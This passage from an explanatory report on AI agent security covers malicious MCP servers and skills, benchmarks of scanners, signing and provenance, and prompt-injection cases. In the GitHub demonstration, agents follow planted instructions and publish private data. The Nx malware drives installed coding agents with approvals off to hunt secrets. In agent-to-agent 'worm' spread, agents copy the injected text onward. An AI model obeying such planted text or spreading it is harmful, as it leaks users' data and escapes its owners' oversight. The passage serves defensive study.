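The altered copy appeared to use a normal model provider but sent all its requests to the attackers' server. Ordinary use of the agent therefore gave the attackers the user's prompts, the files the agent read and the output of its tools. When Elastic Security Labs tested it, the agent passed on the contents of a local file after reading it once. The Hacker News' *Fake Web3 Accelerator Uses npm Packages to Spread Malware* (2026) reports that the campaign also spread conventional malware, including password stealers for Windows and a backdoor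 for macOS.

### Malware that runs before the first tool call

Many agents ask for permission before they use a tool. On 26 November 2026 the security company Apiiro described two MCP servers whose malware ran without a tool call. The servers' stated purpose was to help traders on the cryptocurrency exchanges Lighter and Aster check their trading volume and reward points.

The Hacker News' *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (2026) describes fake servers that users had to download from GitHub and add to an agent such as Claude, Cursor or Cline. When the agent started the server, a hidden task started too. In Apiiro's test on Windows, the server fetched its malicious program after about 18 seconds, before the agent had called any tool.

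The malware included a password stealer and a program that monitored the clipboard. When the user copied a cryptocurrency address to make a payment, that program replaced it with one of the attackers' addresses.

Asking the user to approve tool calls does not protect against a malicious server. Approval controls only what the model can request from the server, while the malware runs with the user's permissions as soon as the server starts. ThreatRoundup's *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Rob You* (2026) notes that the attack involves neither prompt injection nor a bug in the agent. It would have worked just as well with a model immune to prompt injection. A warning would have to appear before the server starts to be useful, and a user who had just added the server on purpose might well click through it.

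The attackers had also made their projects easy to find and made them look popular. Apiiro tried 54 searches that a developer might run on GitHub, and one of the group's projects came first in 18 of them. Of 1,319 accounts that had starred, copied or posted on the projects Apiiro measured, 1,222 looked like fakes created in batches.

Earlier attackers had used similar tricks. Security Affairs' *SmartLoader hackers clone Oura MCP project to spread StealC malware* describes a group that copied an MCP server for the Oura health ring, used a network of fake accounts to make the copy look credible, and submitted the malicious version to public MCP registries. The security company Island found more than 800 GitHub projects posing as skills or MCP servers, which appeared more than 600 times in public registries and catalogues. The wave peaked in April 2026.

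### Why downloads are not victims

Reports of these campaigns usually lead with a large number of downloads or installs. A download produces a victim only if the malicious version reaches a real user's computer, its code or instructions take effect, and there is something to steal. A download count measures only the start of this process, and it can include test machines and repeat downloads by the same person.

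The skills that Zenity Labs found had more than 1.7 million installs in total by 2 August. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* put this number in its headline, although the article explains that it doesn't represent unique users. The total adds up the counters of several related skills, many from the same project. Several counters stood near 300,000, which suggests that they were often counting the same installations. Some installs also came before 11 July, while the skills were still clean. Zenity Labs says it doesn't know how many people the attack affected.

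Koi estimated the number of postmark-mcp victims from the package's download count. It started with 1,500 downloads a week and assumed that 20% were in active use, which gave about 300 organisations. It then assumed that each sent 10 to 50 emails a day, for a total of 3,000 to 15,000 stolen emails daily. Koi calls this guesswork and states no basis for the 20%. The Hacker News reports 1,643 downloads over the package's whole life, including the harmless versions.

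Some figures also cover more than the attack under discussion. Island's report gives more than 14 million downloads, but for a wider operation with about 7,600 malicious projects, most of which didn't pose as skills or MCP servers. By contrast, Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign* reports nearly 100 installations of one malicious skill on ClawHub. The Apiiro case has no victim count, only a record of money reaching the attackers' wallets.

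Download counts can also be too low because they leave out copies that people share directly. Zenity Labs warns that the malicious instructions may survive in other projects after the registry has deleted the originals. One installation can also harm several people. Anyone who received an email sent through a compromised copy of postmark-mcp may have had their correspondence exposed, even if they installed nothing themselves.

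## Screening and signing tools

ClawHub first responded to malicious skills by letting users report them, which helps only after someone has noticed a problem. A registry can also check different things about a tool before publishing it, and a company can repeat those checks before its agents install the tool.

| Check | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher identity | Who controls the account or web domain behind the tool | Whether that person is honest |
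| Static scanning | Whether the files contain known malware or listed patterns | What the code is for |
| Test run in isolation | What the tool did during that run | What it would do later, or with other inputs |
| Review by a language model | Whether the files seem to fit the tool's stated purpose | Anything with certainty, since models disagree and the reviewed text may mislead them |
| Signed release | That the files haven't changed since the holder of a key signed them | Whether the files are safe |
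| Software bill of materials | Which components the maker lists | Whether the list is complete or the components harmless |
| SLSA build level | How well the record of a package's origin resists forgery | Whether the original source code is harmless |

A static scanner examines files without running them, so it can process a whole registry quickly. A test run takes longer but records actual behaviour, and its results can be hard to reproduce. *MalSkills* retrieved 57 of the 157 skills that Liu and colleagues had confirmed as malicious and put them through the same published pipeline, which detected only six. One plausible reason is that some of the outside servers these skills relied on had gone offline.

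### What ClawHub added in 2026

In February 2026 OpenClaw announced that VirusTotal would scan every skill published on ClawHub. ClawHub packs a skill's files into one archive and computes its hash. If VirusTotal has already analysed an archive with that hash, ClawHub uses the existing verdict. Otherwise it uploads the archive to VirusTotal, where a language model reads the instructions and scripts and summarises what they would do. ClawHub automatically approves skills with a benign verdict, puts a warning on suspicious ones and blocks downloads of malicious ones. It rescans all active skills daily.

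OpenClaw warned at the time that this was "not a silver bullet" against harmful instructions written in ordinary language. It also built ClawScan, which began as a Codex agent instructed to look for the risks on OWASP's list.

Since June, ClawScan has used three scanners: ClawHub's own static analysis, VirusTotal, and NVIDIA's SkillSpector. SkillSpector combines fixed rules with a language model to look for hidden instructions, excessive permissions and differences between a skill's stated purpose and its behaviour. According to OpenClaw, ClawScan labels each skill clean, suspicious or malicious based on the three results and the skill's origin and moderation history. SkillSpector's findings alone don't block a skill. Each skill also has a Skill Card that lists its publisher, source, abilities and ClawScan findings.

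In *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026), Koc, Rivera and other researchers from OpenClaw and NVIDIA compared the scanners on 67,453 skills. The figures below show the share of skills each scanner flagged, overall and by ClawScan's final verdict.

| Scanner | All skills | Clean (41,743) | Suspicious (25,504) | Malicious (206) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 7.7% | 4.4% | 12.7% | 72.8% |
| Static analysis | 6.6% | 3.2% | 12.0% | 12.6% |
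| SkillSpector | 48.7% | 32.7% | 75.3% | 6.8% |

The three scanners rarely flagged the same skills. Of the skills flagged by at least one scanner, 81.9% were flagged by only one, and 468 were flagged by all three. Any two scanners agreed on at most 10.4% of the skills that either had flagged. ClawScan also used origin and moderation history to classify 50 skills as malicious that none of the scanners had flagged.

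Koc and colleagues attribute the disagreement to specialisation, because VirusTotal looks for known malware while SkillSpector looks for risky instructions and permissions. This is probably part of the reason, but low overlap could also mean that each scanner raises many false alarms. The data can't distinguish between these explanations. The table measures the scanners' agreement but not their accuracy, because the final verdicts came from a language model that had already been given the scanners' results.

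### Why file or network access proves little

An email-summarising skill and a password stealer both read private data and send it somewhere. They differ in whether the user asked for the transfer and where the data goes.

One skill in the ClawHub data copies meeting notes to the user's computer using their existing login. SkillSpector gave it a risk score of 100, compared with an average of 59.3 for suspicious skills, but ClawScan rated it clean because it disclosed what it did. Another skill, which a known OpenClaw maintainer wrote to control a Roku device, received a suspicious verdict because it could also take commands through channels that its description did not properly disclose. Koc and colleagues do not accuse the maintainer of malice.

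They also report that SkillSpector raised more warnings about data leaving the computer for clean skills (1,196) than for suspicious ones (996), because there were many more clean skills. The warning applied to 2.9% of clean skills and 3.9% of suspicious ones, so it separated them only weakly. Warnings about dangerous code execution separated them better, applying to 0.7% of clean skills and 5.2% of suspicious ones.

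*MalSkills* tries to take purpose into account by tracing how data moves between a skill's files. It first lists sensitive operations, such as reading a password file or contacting a server. It then builds a graph linking operations that handle the same data, which can show that one file reads a password and another sends it out. Finally, it uses fixed rules and a language model to determine whether the linked operations amount to an attack.

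In a test on 100 malicious and 100 harmless skills, the full system caught 92 of the malicious ones and wrongly flagged 5 of the harmless ones. Without the language model in the final step, it caught 82 and wrongly flagged 49. The rules could find suspicious operations but were much worse at identifying which ones had a legitimate purpose.

### Catches and false alarms

*MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) is a broader comparison of 12 scanner set-ups, run on 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 harmless ones. Of the malicious skills, 703 came from real attacks and 27 from scanners' own test suites. A language model wrote the other 3,214, which cover 108 combinations of attack method, harmful behaviour and placement within the skill.

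The researchers ran each generated skill with an agent in an isolated container and kept it only if system monitoring or a second language model confirmed the attack. For attacks made of instructions alone, they also kept skills that the agent recognised and refused, which may have made this group somewhat easier to detect.

Six of the 12 set-ups show the range of results.

| Scanner | Method | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged |
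|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry Skill Scanner, full mode | Rules and a language model | 98.4% | 937 (23.4%) |
| Cisco Skill Scanner, with model | Rules and a language model | 92.7% | 1,465 (36.6%) |
| AI-Infra-Guard | Language model | 86.6% | 620 (15.5%) |
| Cisco Skill Scanner, static | Rules | 35.6% | 384 (9.6%) |
| Snyk Agent Scan | Rules | 28.7% | 82 (2.1%) |
| VirusTotal | Many antivirus engines | 21.6% | 4 (0.1%) |

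VirusTotal's four false alarms understate how often it flags harmless skills. The harmless skills tested were the most downloaded ones that had passed ClawHub's screening, which includes VirusTotal. ClawHub would already have blocked any that VirusTotal classified as malicious.

The abstract says that the strongest scanner "collapses" on prompt injection, but in the detailed results Sentry's full mode caught 97.6% of these attacks. Other scanners did catch a smaller share of prompt injections than of code attacks. AI-Infra-Guard, for example, caught 99.2% of attacks through code and 74.8% of those through instructions.

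VirusTotal caught 87.9% of the 703 real malicious skills, compared with 21.6% overall. Most of the real skills delivered malware, and VirusTotal caught 99.3% of those, but only 9.1% of the 33 that stole credentials directly. Two accounts had published 81% of the real skills, so a high score on this group mainly shows that a scanner detects those two publishers' methods.

False alarms matter more when malicious skills are rare. If p is the share of skills that are malicious, c the catch rate and f the false-alarm rate, then the share of alarms that are correct is

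pc / (pc + (1 − p)f)

Suppose 1% of a registry's 10,000 skills are malicious. At the rates in the table, Sentry's full mode would catch 98 of the 100 malicious skills but also flag about 2,300 harmless ones, so only 4% of its alarms would be correct. The registry couldn't reasonably block every flagged skill, so somebody would have to review them.

That estimate may be too pessimistic for a whole registry. *MalSkills* scanned 150,108 skills from seven registries and flagged 620, of which manual review confirmed 400. At the 5% false-alarm rate from its earlier test, it would have wrongly flagged about 7,500. The harmless skills in that test were popular, and popular skills may use more sensitive functions than the average skill. *MalSkillBench* also used popular skills, so its false-alarm rates may be too high as well. The registry scan doesn't show how many malicious skills *MalSkills* missed.

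Static analysis alone can miss many attacks and raise false alarms. *SkillsMetric* (Chen, Ji and colleagues, 2026) scored skills by features such as suspicious commands, unusual data patterns and flows from credentials to the network. The test used 2,000 harmless skills and 266 adversarial samples covering 16 attack types. Most of the adversarial samples were real skills with an attack added. The system caught 62.4% of the attacks, and 63.4% of its alarms were correct, which implies about 96 false alarms. In cross-validation, which repeats the test on different parts of the data, 89.4% of alarms were correct, but the paper doesn't explain the difference.

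The scanner caught 92.9% of the 28 samples that sent data out, 41.7% of the 12 prompt injections and none of the 11 that damaged files. Deleting files is also a normal part of cleaning up, so the commands alone gave the scanner little evidence of an attack. These rates are rough because some types had so few samples. In a scan of the main instruction files of 138,133 real skills, the scanner flagged 1.75%, and the highest scores went mostly to legitimate security tools.

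The outcome of a language model's review depends on which model does it. In *SkillProbe*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) had eight models audit ClawHub's 20 most downloaded skills. Claude Sonnet 4.6 approved 55% without conditions, while GPT-5.2-Codex approved 95%. The average audit took between 18.5 and 282 seconds, depending on the model. The study didn't include a set of skills known to be malicious or harmless, so its results don't show which model was right.

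The researchers then audited 2,500 popular skills and reported that over 90% "failed to pass rigorous auditing". That figure combines the 59.8% that the system approved with minor findings and the 30.4% that it approved conditionally; 9.9% had no findings. The conditional share stayed between about 20% and 35% at every level of popularity, so a high download count did not indicate a better result.

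*SKILLLITE* (Ou, Deng and colleagues, 2026) presents a scanner for companies that can't send private code to an outside model for review. It is built around small models that run locally. Fixed analysers first collect the relevant evidence, so the model has less to process. The scanner's F1 score was 0.905 on *MalSkillBench* and 0.807 on a harder set of confirmed malicious skills from real registries.

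Harmful skills, such as the five that Unit 42 reported, and researchers' test skills have passed these checks. In June 2026 the security company AIR published a harmless test skill through a popular marketplace and promoted it with an Instagram advertisement. *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) reports that every scanner AIR tried marked the skill as safe and that, by AIR's own count, it reached about 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts. The skill collected only the user's email address. The Hacker News (2026) adds that GitHub stars and the skill's open-source reputation gave no warning either.

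### What the MCP Registry requires

The official Model Context Protocol (MCP) Registry, which opened as a preview in September 2025, checks publishers' identities but leaves code scanning to others. According to its documentation, a publisher must prove control of the GitHub account or web domain in the server's name. If the server is an npm package, the package's metadata must also contain the server's name, which stops people from listing somebody else's package as their own.

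For one package format, MCPB, the publisher must supply a hash of the file. The registry doesn't check that the hash is correct, but the user's client compares it with the downloaded file before installation.

These rules would not have kept out postmark-mcp, because its developer could have registered it under a personal GitHub name, but users could then have seen that the name wasn't Postmark's. The registry's maintainers remove malware and spam when they find them, but under the Model Context Protocol moderation policy, users should "assume minimal-to-no moderation". Companies and marketplaces can build their own registries on top of the official one and add stricter checks.

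### Signatures, build records and lists of parts

To sign a release, a publisher computes the file's hash and signs it with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the file is the one signed with that private key. Koc and colleagues show signing as the last step of ClawHub's planned process, but ClawHub had not introduced it when they wrote.

A signature on a finished package doesn't show how the publisher made it. In the SolarWinds attack, intruders added their code during the build, and the company then signed the result. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a framework for addressing this problem. It relies on provenance, which in SLSA means a verifiable record of where, when and how somebody produced a piece of software. Its build levels are cumulative:

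- Level 0 offers no guarantees.
- Level 1 requires a record of how the package was built and from what source. The record helps to find mistakes but is easy to forge.
- Level 2 requires a hosted build service to create and sign the record, which makes changes after the build easier to detect.
- Level 3 requires the service to isolate builds from one another and keep the signing key out of their reach, which makes tampering during the build much harder.

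None of the levels shows that the source code is harmless. A publisher can put a password stealer in the source, build it at level 3, and get an accurate record of the build.

SLSA fits some agent tools better than others. Many skills are mostly text and need little building, so provenance would mainly show which repository and revision the files came from. Users of a remote MCP server don't receive a package and have to trust the supplier's account of what is running.

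A software bill of materials lists the components in a program. When a component turns out to be unsafe, a company that keeps these lists can search them instead of inspecting every program it uses. Skills have no standard way to declare dependencies, so someone would first have to compile the list, and it would still leave out whatever the agent chooses during a task.

### The version reviewed and the version run

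A scan or signature applies only to the files it covered, not to anything else the agent later runs. A client can ensure that the agent runs those same files by pinning the hash of everything in the package, not just the tool's description.

The simplest way to handle content that a tool fetches from elsewhere is to include it in the package before review. Otherwise, the client can pin the remote file too, so that each new version needs a fresh check. ClawHub's daily rescans help catch malware that antivirus engines didn't recognise at first, but they don't cover material outside the archive.

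Pinning delays useful updates, including security fixes, and it can't work for information that is supposed to change, such as a weather forecast. That material needs a check each time the agent fetches it.

### What a signature is worth

The main objection to signing is that it shows who made a tool, while the damage often comes from what the tool does or how someone uses it. In the WhatsApp demonstration, the tool that sent the stolen messages was genuine, so a valid signature on it would not have stopped the attack. The developer of postmark-mcp could have signed the malicious version with the same key as the 15 harmless ones.

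Signing protects against substitution. If users' clients had accepted only packages signed by Postmark, the copied server would have failed the check even while its code was still harmless. This works only if the client can already identify Postmark's key. Signing also gives less protection if attackers steal the key or take over the publisher's account, although a missing or unusual build record might still reveal the attack.

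Signatures also make publishers more accountable by tying their releases to one key. Investigators who find a malicious tool can look for others signed with the same key, and the registry can ban the key. How much this deters an attacker depends on how hard it is to replace the identity behind the key. ClawHub once accepted any GitHub account that was at least a week old, and an attacker who loses one of those can easily open another.

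Signed releases make it easier to recall a bad tool. When postmark-mcp disappeared from npm, the copies people had already installed kept running. A client that checked a list of withdrawn releases each time it started a server could have stopped them.

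## Misuse of an agent's own permissions

An agent could misuse its tools even if the company installs only signed and reviewed ones. For example, text in a blog post could cause a travel-booking agent to book the wrong hotel through the company's real booking system.

### What the model chooses and what it is given

Two different failures can lead to such misuse, and the formula that Jiang and colleagues give for a tool call helps to separate them:

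Invoke(T, θ, C) → (o, Δ)

When the travel agent books a hotel, T is the booking tool; θ is the hotel, dates and price; C is the company's login and everything it gives access to; o is the confirmation; and Δ is the payment.

The model chooses T and θ for each call, but it normally doesn't control C, because someone has already connected the accounts, perhaps months before and for a different task. Jiang and colleagues observe that agents often hold broad permissions and long-lived credentials so that no task fails for lack of access.

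An agent has excess authority when its context makes possible side effects that the present task does not need. For example, an agent that books travel may need only to read one employee's calendar and pay one hotel, but its login may also let it read everyone's calendar and cancel other people's trips. An attacker who deceives the agent can try to make it do any of these things.

Harmful arguments to a tool call are a separate problem from excessive permissions and can occur without them. Suppose an agent may book any Berlin hotel for up to €250 a night. That permission is reasonable, but it covers hundreds of hotels, so an attacker can steer the arguments θ towards a particular one without making the agent exceed its authority.

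The two cases differ in whether narrower permissions, still wide enough for the job, would have blocked the call. Such permissions would have kept the agent out of other people's calendars. They would have prevented the wrong booking only if they had named the hotel, but choosing the hotel was the agent's job. When a user leaves more decisions to an agent, the permissions the task needs also allow a wider range of harmful arguments in the agent's calls.

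An agent can supply harmful arguments to a tool by mistake as well as under an attacker's influence, and Jiang and colleagues cite tests of both problems. In InjecAgent (2024), planted instructions led agents to make unauthorised transfers or leak data when nothing checked permissions before the call. ToolEmu (2024), which simulates tools so that no real damage can occur, found that agents often misjudged the effects of valid calls and sometimes deleted data irreversibly.

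### A comparison with web servers

Server-side request forgery is a similar, long-standing attack on web servers. The attacker gives a server an address to fetch, and the server fetches it from inside a private network that the attacker can't enter.

Jiang and colleagues compare this to argument injection. The agent corresponds to the server, θ to the address, and C to the server's position inside the network. In both cases, the attacker influences how a trusted program uses its access without having that access.

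A web developer can check an address against a list of permitted addresses before the server fetches it. Some of an agent's tool arguments can be checked the same way, such as the account number that receives a payment. A list of permitted hotels, or of permitted sentences in an email, is much harder to write. A harmful argument may also be hard to trace, because the attacker supplies only prose and the model derives the argument from it.

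Microsoft examined AutoGen Studio, an interface for building multi-agent prototypes, and found that web content could cause an attacker's code to run on the computer if the prototype ran without safeguards. Many programs on a developer's machine accept requests from that same machine with few checks, on the assumption that outsiders can't send any. An agent that browses the open web and can also reach those programs can give outsiders a way to send them requests. AutoGen Studio's documentation describes it as a tool for prototypes, so the finding applies mainly to people who run it in other ways or leave a prototype unprotected.

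### The GitHub demonstration

GitHub hosts software projects in public and private repositories, and its official MCP server lets an agent read and change them on a user's behalf. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (26 May 2025) showed how a stranger could use this server to access private repositories without modifying the server's code.

The researchers set up a demonstration GitHub account with a public repository for a Pacman game and several private repositories. Any GitHub user can file an issue, such as a bug report, on a public repository. The researchers filed one that contained instructions for an agent. They then connected Claude Desktop, running Claude 4 Opus, to the account and asked it to look at the open issues.

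The agent read the issues and followed the instructions in the planted one. It fetched information from the private repositories and put it into a pull request (a proposed change to the code) on the Pacman repository, where anyone could read it. The pull request included the names of private projects and the account owner's salary and plan to move to South America. The owner and the data existed only for the demonstration.

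The agent read an issue, read a repository and proposed a change, all of which are ordinary uses of the server. The attack needed a login that covered both the public and the private repositories, a user who asked about the issues, and approval for the calls. Claude Desktop asks for confirmation of each call by default, but Invariant Labs says that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching. It doesn't report how many users do this or how often the attack succeeds.

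The main problem was that the agent had more access than it needed. An agent that reviews bug reports for a public game doesn't need to see its owner's private projects, and with a login limited to the game's repository, it would have had nothing secret to publish. Invariant Labs recommends a rule that limits the agent to one repository per session. This would also block legitimate work that spans two repositories, which may be why people grant wider access.

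Invariant Labs argues that GitHub can't fix the problem alone, because the server carried out its requests correctly and the fault lies in how the agent combined the server's functions. The company has an interest in this conclusion because it sells software that monitors agents, but the limits of GitHub's later change give the argument some support. In August 2025, GitHub began scanning its MCP server's tool calls for secrets such as access tokens when the calls involve public repositories (GitHub, 2025). This blocks one valuable kind of theft, but the scan would probably have let the demonstration's pull request through, because a salary or a plan to emigrate doesn't look like an access token.

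### The lethal trifecta

Three weeks after the GitHub demonstration, Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, gave the general pattern a name. An attacker can steal data through an agent that has all three of these:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or images an attacker could have supplied
- a way to communicate with the outside that could carry the data away.

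The GitHub server alone let an agent read private data, take in strangers' text and send data out. More often, these capabilities come from separate tools, such as a calendar, a web search and a messaging tool. A user who adds them one at a time may not notice when the agent has all three capabilities. A reviewer could reasonably approve each tool alone, because the danger comes from the combination. Neither the tools' suppliers nor a registry's operators can see which tools a user has combined.

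The pattern fits several of the thefts already described.

| Demonstration | Private data | Untrusted content | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | An organisation's emails and documents | An outsider's email | An automatic web request |
| ShadowLeak | Messages in Gmail | An outsider's email | A request from OpenAI's servers |
| WhatsApp | Chat history | Another server's tool description | A WhatsApp message |
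| GitHub | Private repositories | A public issue | A public pull request |

The ways of sending data out, listed in the last column, are easy to underestimate. Few people would think of a pull request as one, and Willison points out that loading an image or showing the user a link can also carry data out. He lists 14 earlier cases of this kind in products from ChatGPT to Slack, dating from April 2023 to February 2025. The vendors fixed almost all of his examples promptly, usually by blocking the route the data took out. When users combine tools themselves, no vendor can do that for them.

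Willison's rule is about data theft, but an agent can do other harm without meeting all three conditions. In Tenet Security's "ghostjacking" demonstration, the agent redirected an organisation's domain to the attacker. The attack required untrusted text and permission to change a setting, but the agent didn't have to send out any private data. The same is true when an agent is tricked into booking the wrong hotel. A company that stops an agent from sending data out has protected its secrets, but it still has to consider what a deceived agent could change or delete.

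### When the credentials themselves leak

An agent's context C can itself be worth stealing. One version of Claude Code runs in a project's automated workflows on GitHub, where it can respond to issues and proposed changes. These workflows often hold secrets, such as the keys needed to publish a new release.

Microsoft found that this version of the agent could expose a workflow's secrets after reading untrusted issues, comments or descriptions of proposed changes. The agent could already strip secrets from the environment of the commands it launched, but this protection did not cover all its actions.

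A leaked key is worse than a leaked document because it also lets the attacker act. The attacker can use the key from another computer, even after the agent's session has ended, until somebody revokes it. Once the key has leaked, limits on the agent's behaviour cannot stop the attacker, who no longer needs the agent.

### Borrowing a developer's rights

In the GitHub demonstration, an outsider planted the issue. An attacker inside a company may already have some access and want more. Underhill (2026) reported research on this kind of attack in *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* on 22 July 2026. Companies use Azure DevOps, Microsoft's service for storing code and managing software projects, to keep projects separate and decide who may see each one.

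An attacker with access to one project can hide instructions in it. When a developer asks an AI agent to review the project, the agent reads the instructions and follows them with the developer's permissions, which may extend to sensitive data the attacker can't open. A contractor with access only to a minor project could use this attack to get material from a major one.

This attack is harder for a stranger than the GitHub attack because it requires access to a project, not just a free account. The harm depends on whose agent reads the text, since a junior developer's agent may reach little beyond the project, while a senior reviewer's could reach much of the company's code. According to Underhill, Microsoft acknowledged and triaged the report, and Microsoft's existing protection against hidden instructions applied unevenly.

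### One agent asking another

Companies sometimes split a job among several agents and give each one fewer permissions. The travel agent, for example, could be split into a search agent that reads the web but can't spend money and a booking agent that holds the company card but never reads web pages. In theory, no single agent can then both read text from strangers and make payments.

The two agents still have to exchange messages in ordinary language. If a blog post deceives the search agent, that agent may report to the booking agent that the employee has chosen a certain hotel and wants it booked at once. The booking agent has no obvious reason to reject the message. It pays with its own credentials, so the search agent has caused a payment that it was not permitted to make itself.

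Jiang and colleagues cite work by Ji and colleagues (2026) that formalises this as privilege escalation, in which a component with few privileges triggers tools that need many. If C₁ is the search agent's context and C₂ the booking agent's, then whoever controls the search agent's messages can reach up to

R(C₁) ∪ R(C₂)

where ∪ joins the two sets. An auditor who looks at each agent's permissions separately would see only R(C₁) beside the search agent's name. The true reach is somewhere between the two, depending on which requests the booking agent accepts.

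Privilege escalation in ordinary software usually exploits a bug that lets a program do something its designers meant to prevent. Here, the misuse goes through a channel that the designers built so that one agent could send requests to another. They can't simply close it, and any rule that separates proper requests from improper ones has to handle free text. Jiang and colleagues add that no person has to approve the step between the agents, which makes the misuse hard to notice, and a completed payment or deletion may be hard to reverse.

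Splitting the job between a search agent and a booking agent still helps if the booking agent accepts only a few fixed fields, such as a hotel's identifier and two dates. This reduces the excess authority, because the search agent can't make the booking agent empty the account, but the search agent can still pass harmful arguments, such as the identifier of the wrong hotel.

### Passing for the user

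In all of these cases, text from the wrong source influenced a model. An attacker can also pose as the user instead of supplying such text. Claude for Chrome is a browser extension that lets Anthropic's Claude act on websites where the user is already signed in. The Hacker News (2026) reported in July that another extension in the same browser could start some of Claude for Chrome's tasks.

Earlier, in late April, the browser security company LayerX had disclosed ClaudeBleed, a flaw in how Claude's browser extension handled requests from the claude.ai website. The extension checked that a request came from the site but not which script on the site had sent it. Another extension with no special permissions could therefore run a script there and give Claude any prompt. In its demonstration, LayerX used the flaw to bypass confirmations and act in Gmail, Google Drive and GitHub.

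Anthropic responded in May by limiting outside requests to nine fixed tasks, so other extensions could no longer write Claude for Chrome's prompt. Three of the tasks are practice exercises for new users, three work with the sites of DoorDash, Salesforce and Zillow, and three read the user's Gmail, latest Google document and calendar. Manifold Security then found that other extensions could still start one of the nine tasks, because Claude for Chrome didn't check whether a click came from a person or a script.

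Manifold rates the flaw 7.7 out of 10 (high) in the default mode, where the user has to approve the task before it reads anything. If the user has switched on "Act without asking", the task runs silently, and Manifold raises its rating to 9.6 (critical). Both scores come from Manifold, which found the flaw, because nobody had published an official entry for it by mid-July.

An extension must be able to run a script on claude.ai to forge the click that starts the Gmail task, so Constantin's (2026) claim in *AI agent security* that any installed extension can do this is slightly too broad. Many people have an extension with that access, because ad blockers and similar extensions often ask for access to every site. A rogue extension could start the task but couldn't change what it asks for. Manifold demonstrated the forged click, but The Hacker News doesn't report that anyone had stolen mail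 with it.

Manifold also found that the extension's side panel reads its permission mode from its own URL, so a URL that specifies the right mode opens the panel with approvals already off. This weakness isn't dangerous alone, because only the extension can currently build such a URL. If a later bug let another program build one, the forged click would work silently even for users who had never switched approvals off.

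Manifold reported both problems to Anthropic on 21 May. Anthropic acknowledged them the next day and then closed both reports. It said the forged click was covered by the ClaudeBleed report, which would stay open until a complete fix. It also said that only the extension sets the permission mode, for tasks the user has already told it to run unattended. By 9 June Anthropic had marked the internal report as resolved, but Manifold found the relevant code unchanged in version 1.0.80, which was released on 7 July, eight versions after the one it first tested. The Hacker News unpacked that version and confirmed both problems. As of 14 July, Anthropic had issued no patch, advisory or public reply.

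Manifold classifies the forged click as indirect prompt injection. The label fits loosely at best, since Anthropic wrote every word Claude receives. The flaw affects Opus, Sonnet and Fable, and even a model that perfectly separated instructions from data would still carry out the task.

The case also shows that the formula for a tool call, Invoke(T, θ, C), lacks a term for who requested the call. The tool is genuine, Anthropic fixed the arguments, and the user might want exactly this access on another occasion, but the request came from the wrong party. One could add the requester as a fourth input and refuse the call unless the requester is entitled to it. Hardy's compiler had the same defect, because it had no way to specify on whose behalf it was writing to a file, and LayerX accordingly called ClaudeBleed a confused-deputy problem.

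### Malware that put installed agents to work

Nx is a widely used open-source tool for building JavaScript projects. On 26 August 2025 attackers published malicious versions of it on npm. Installing one ran a script that collected passwords, access keys and cryptocurrency wallets. In these respects the attack resembled many earlier ones on software packages.

The script also looked for AI agents already on the machine, including Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI and Amazon Q. If it found one, it started the agent with approval prompts turned off and prompted it to search the computer for files likely to contain wallets or secrets. The malware then uploaded what it gathered to public repositories it created in the victims' GitHub accounts, where anyone who found the data could copy it. The malicious versions were gone from npm within hours.

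In the Nx attack, a script running as the user sent a request to genuine agents in the normal way, without using hidden text to deceive them. The script could already read every file the user could, so using the agents gave it no extra access, and tighter permissions for them would not have protected the victims' keys. In Claude for Chrome, by contrast, a forged request gives an extension more access than it had, because the assistant can open accounts the extension can't.

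The agents did the searching. A conventional password stealer needs a list of file names and locations, so it misses secrets kept elsewhere. An agent can work from a description and decide which files look likely to contain secrets. The request given to the agent, like the instructions in a malicious skill, may also go undetected by antivirus software.

Anthropic's position on Cisco's MemoryTrap is that any script running as the user is fully trusted, so such a request would go unchallenged. The reason is practical, since developers often use scripts to start their agents and don't want to approve each step. But the program making the request can then also switch off the prompts meant to check it.

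## Attacks that spread from agent to agent

The Nx malware used agents only on computers it had already reached. If an agent can write to places that other agents read, it could spread an attack to them without any malware, by passing on the text that deceived it.

### The Viral Agent Loop

Suppose the blog post contains instructions for the travel agent to recommend a hotel on the company wiki and to copy the instructions into the entry. A colleague's agent that never visited the blog later searches the wiki for hotels, reads the entry and follows the instructions, copying them into a trip report.

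Jiang and colleagues call this pattern the Viral Agent Loop. With shorter names for the two agents, their formula is

Invoke(A, P) —writes→ Δ and Retrieve(B) ∋ Δ ⊇ P

Agent A acts on a harmful text P, and the action leaves a side effect Δ in the environment, such as a wiki entry containing P. Agent B later retrieves Δ. This is one link in a chain, which continues only if B also writes P somewhere another agent will read it.

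Ordinary software dependencies run one way, from supplier to user, so withdrawing the malicious SolarWinds update at its source stopped its distribution. In a Viral Agent Loop, each compromised agent becomes a new source of the attack, so deleting a malicious blog post doesn't remove the copy an agent has made on a wiki.

Conventional computer worms also turn victims into sources of infection, but many of them need a flaw in the software they attack. A deceived agent can spread an attacker's text using only the permissions its owner gave it.

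### What spread requires

Three things have to happen at every link:

- The harmful text survives copying. If A's summary keeps the hotel recommendation but drops the instruction to copy, B may book the wrong hotel, but it won't pass anything on.
- The agent can write where others read. If A can't edit the wiki or send messages, the harm stays with A.
- The next agent complies. If B treats the entry as information about hotels and nothing more, the chain stops there, although the entry may still deceive another agent later.

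The average number of new infections from each infected agent is roughly

R = k × c × o

Whether an infection spreads depends on R = k × c × o, where k is the number of other agents that read an infected agent's output before somebody cleans that agent up, c is the share of copies of that output in which the malicious instructions survive, and o is the share of readers that obey them. The infection grows if R is above 1 and dies out if R is below 1. If k is 5, for example, it dies out when c × o is below 20%. A defence can therefore stop an outbreak without protecting every agent.

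### Morris II

In *Here Comes The AI Worm*, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024) named their demonstration Morris II after the internet worm of 1988. They ran it in a laboratory on an email assistant they had built. The assistant stored incoming mail and retrieved relevant messages whenever it drafted a new one. The data consisted of 100 emails for each of 20 employees of the energy company Enron. Most tests used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash model.

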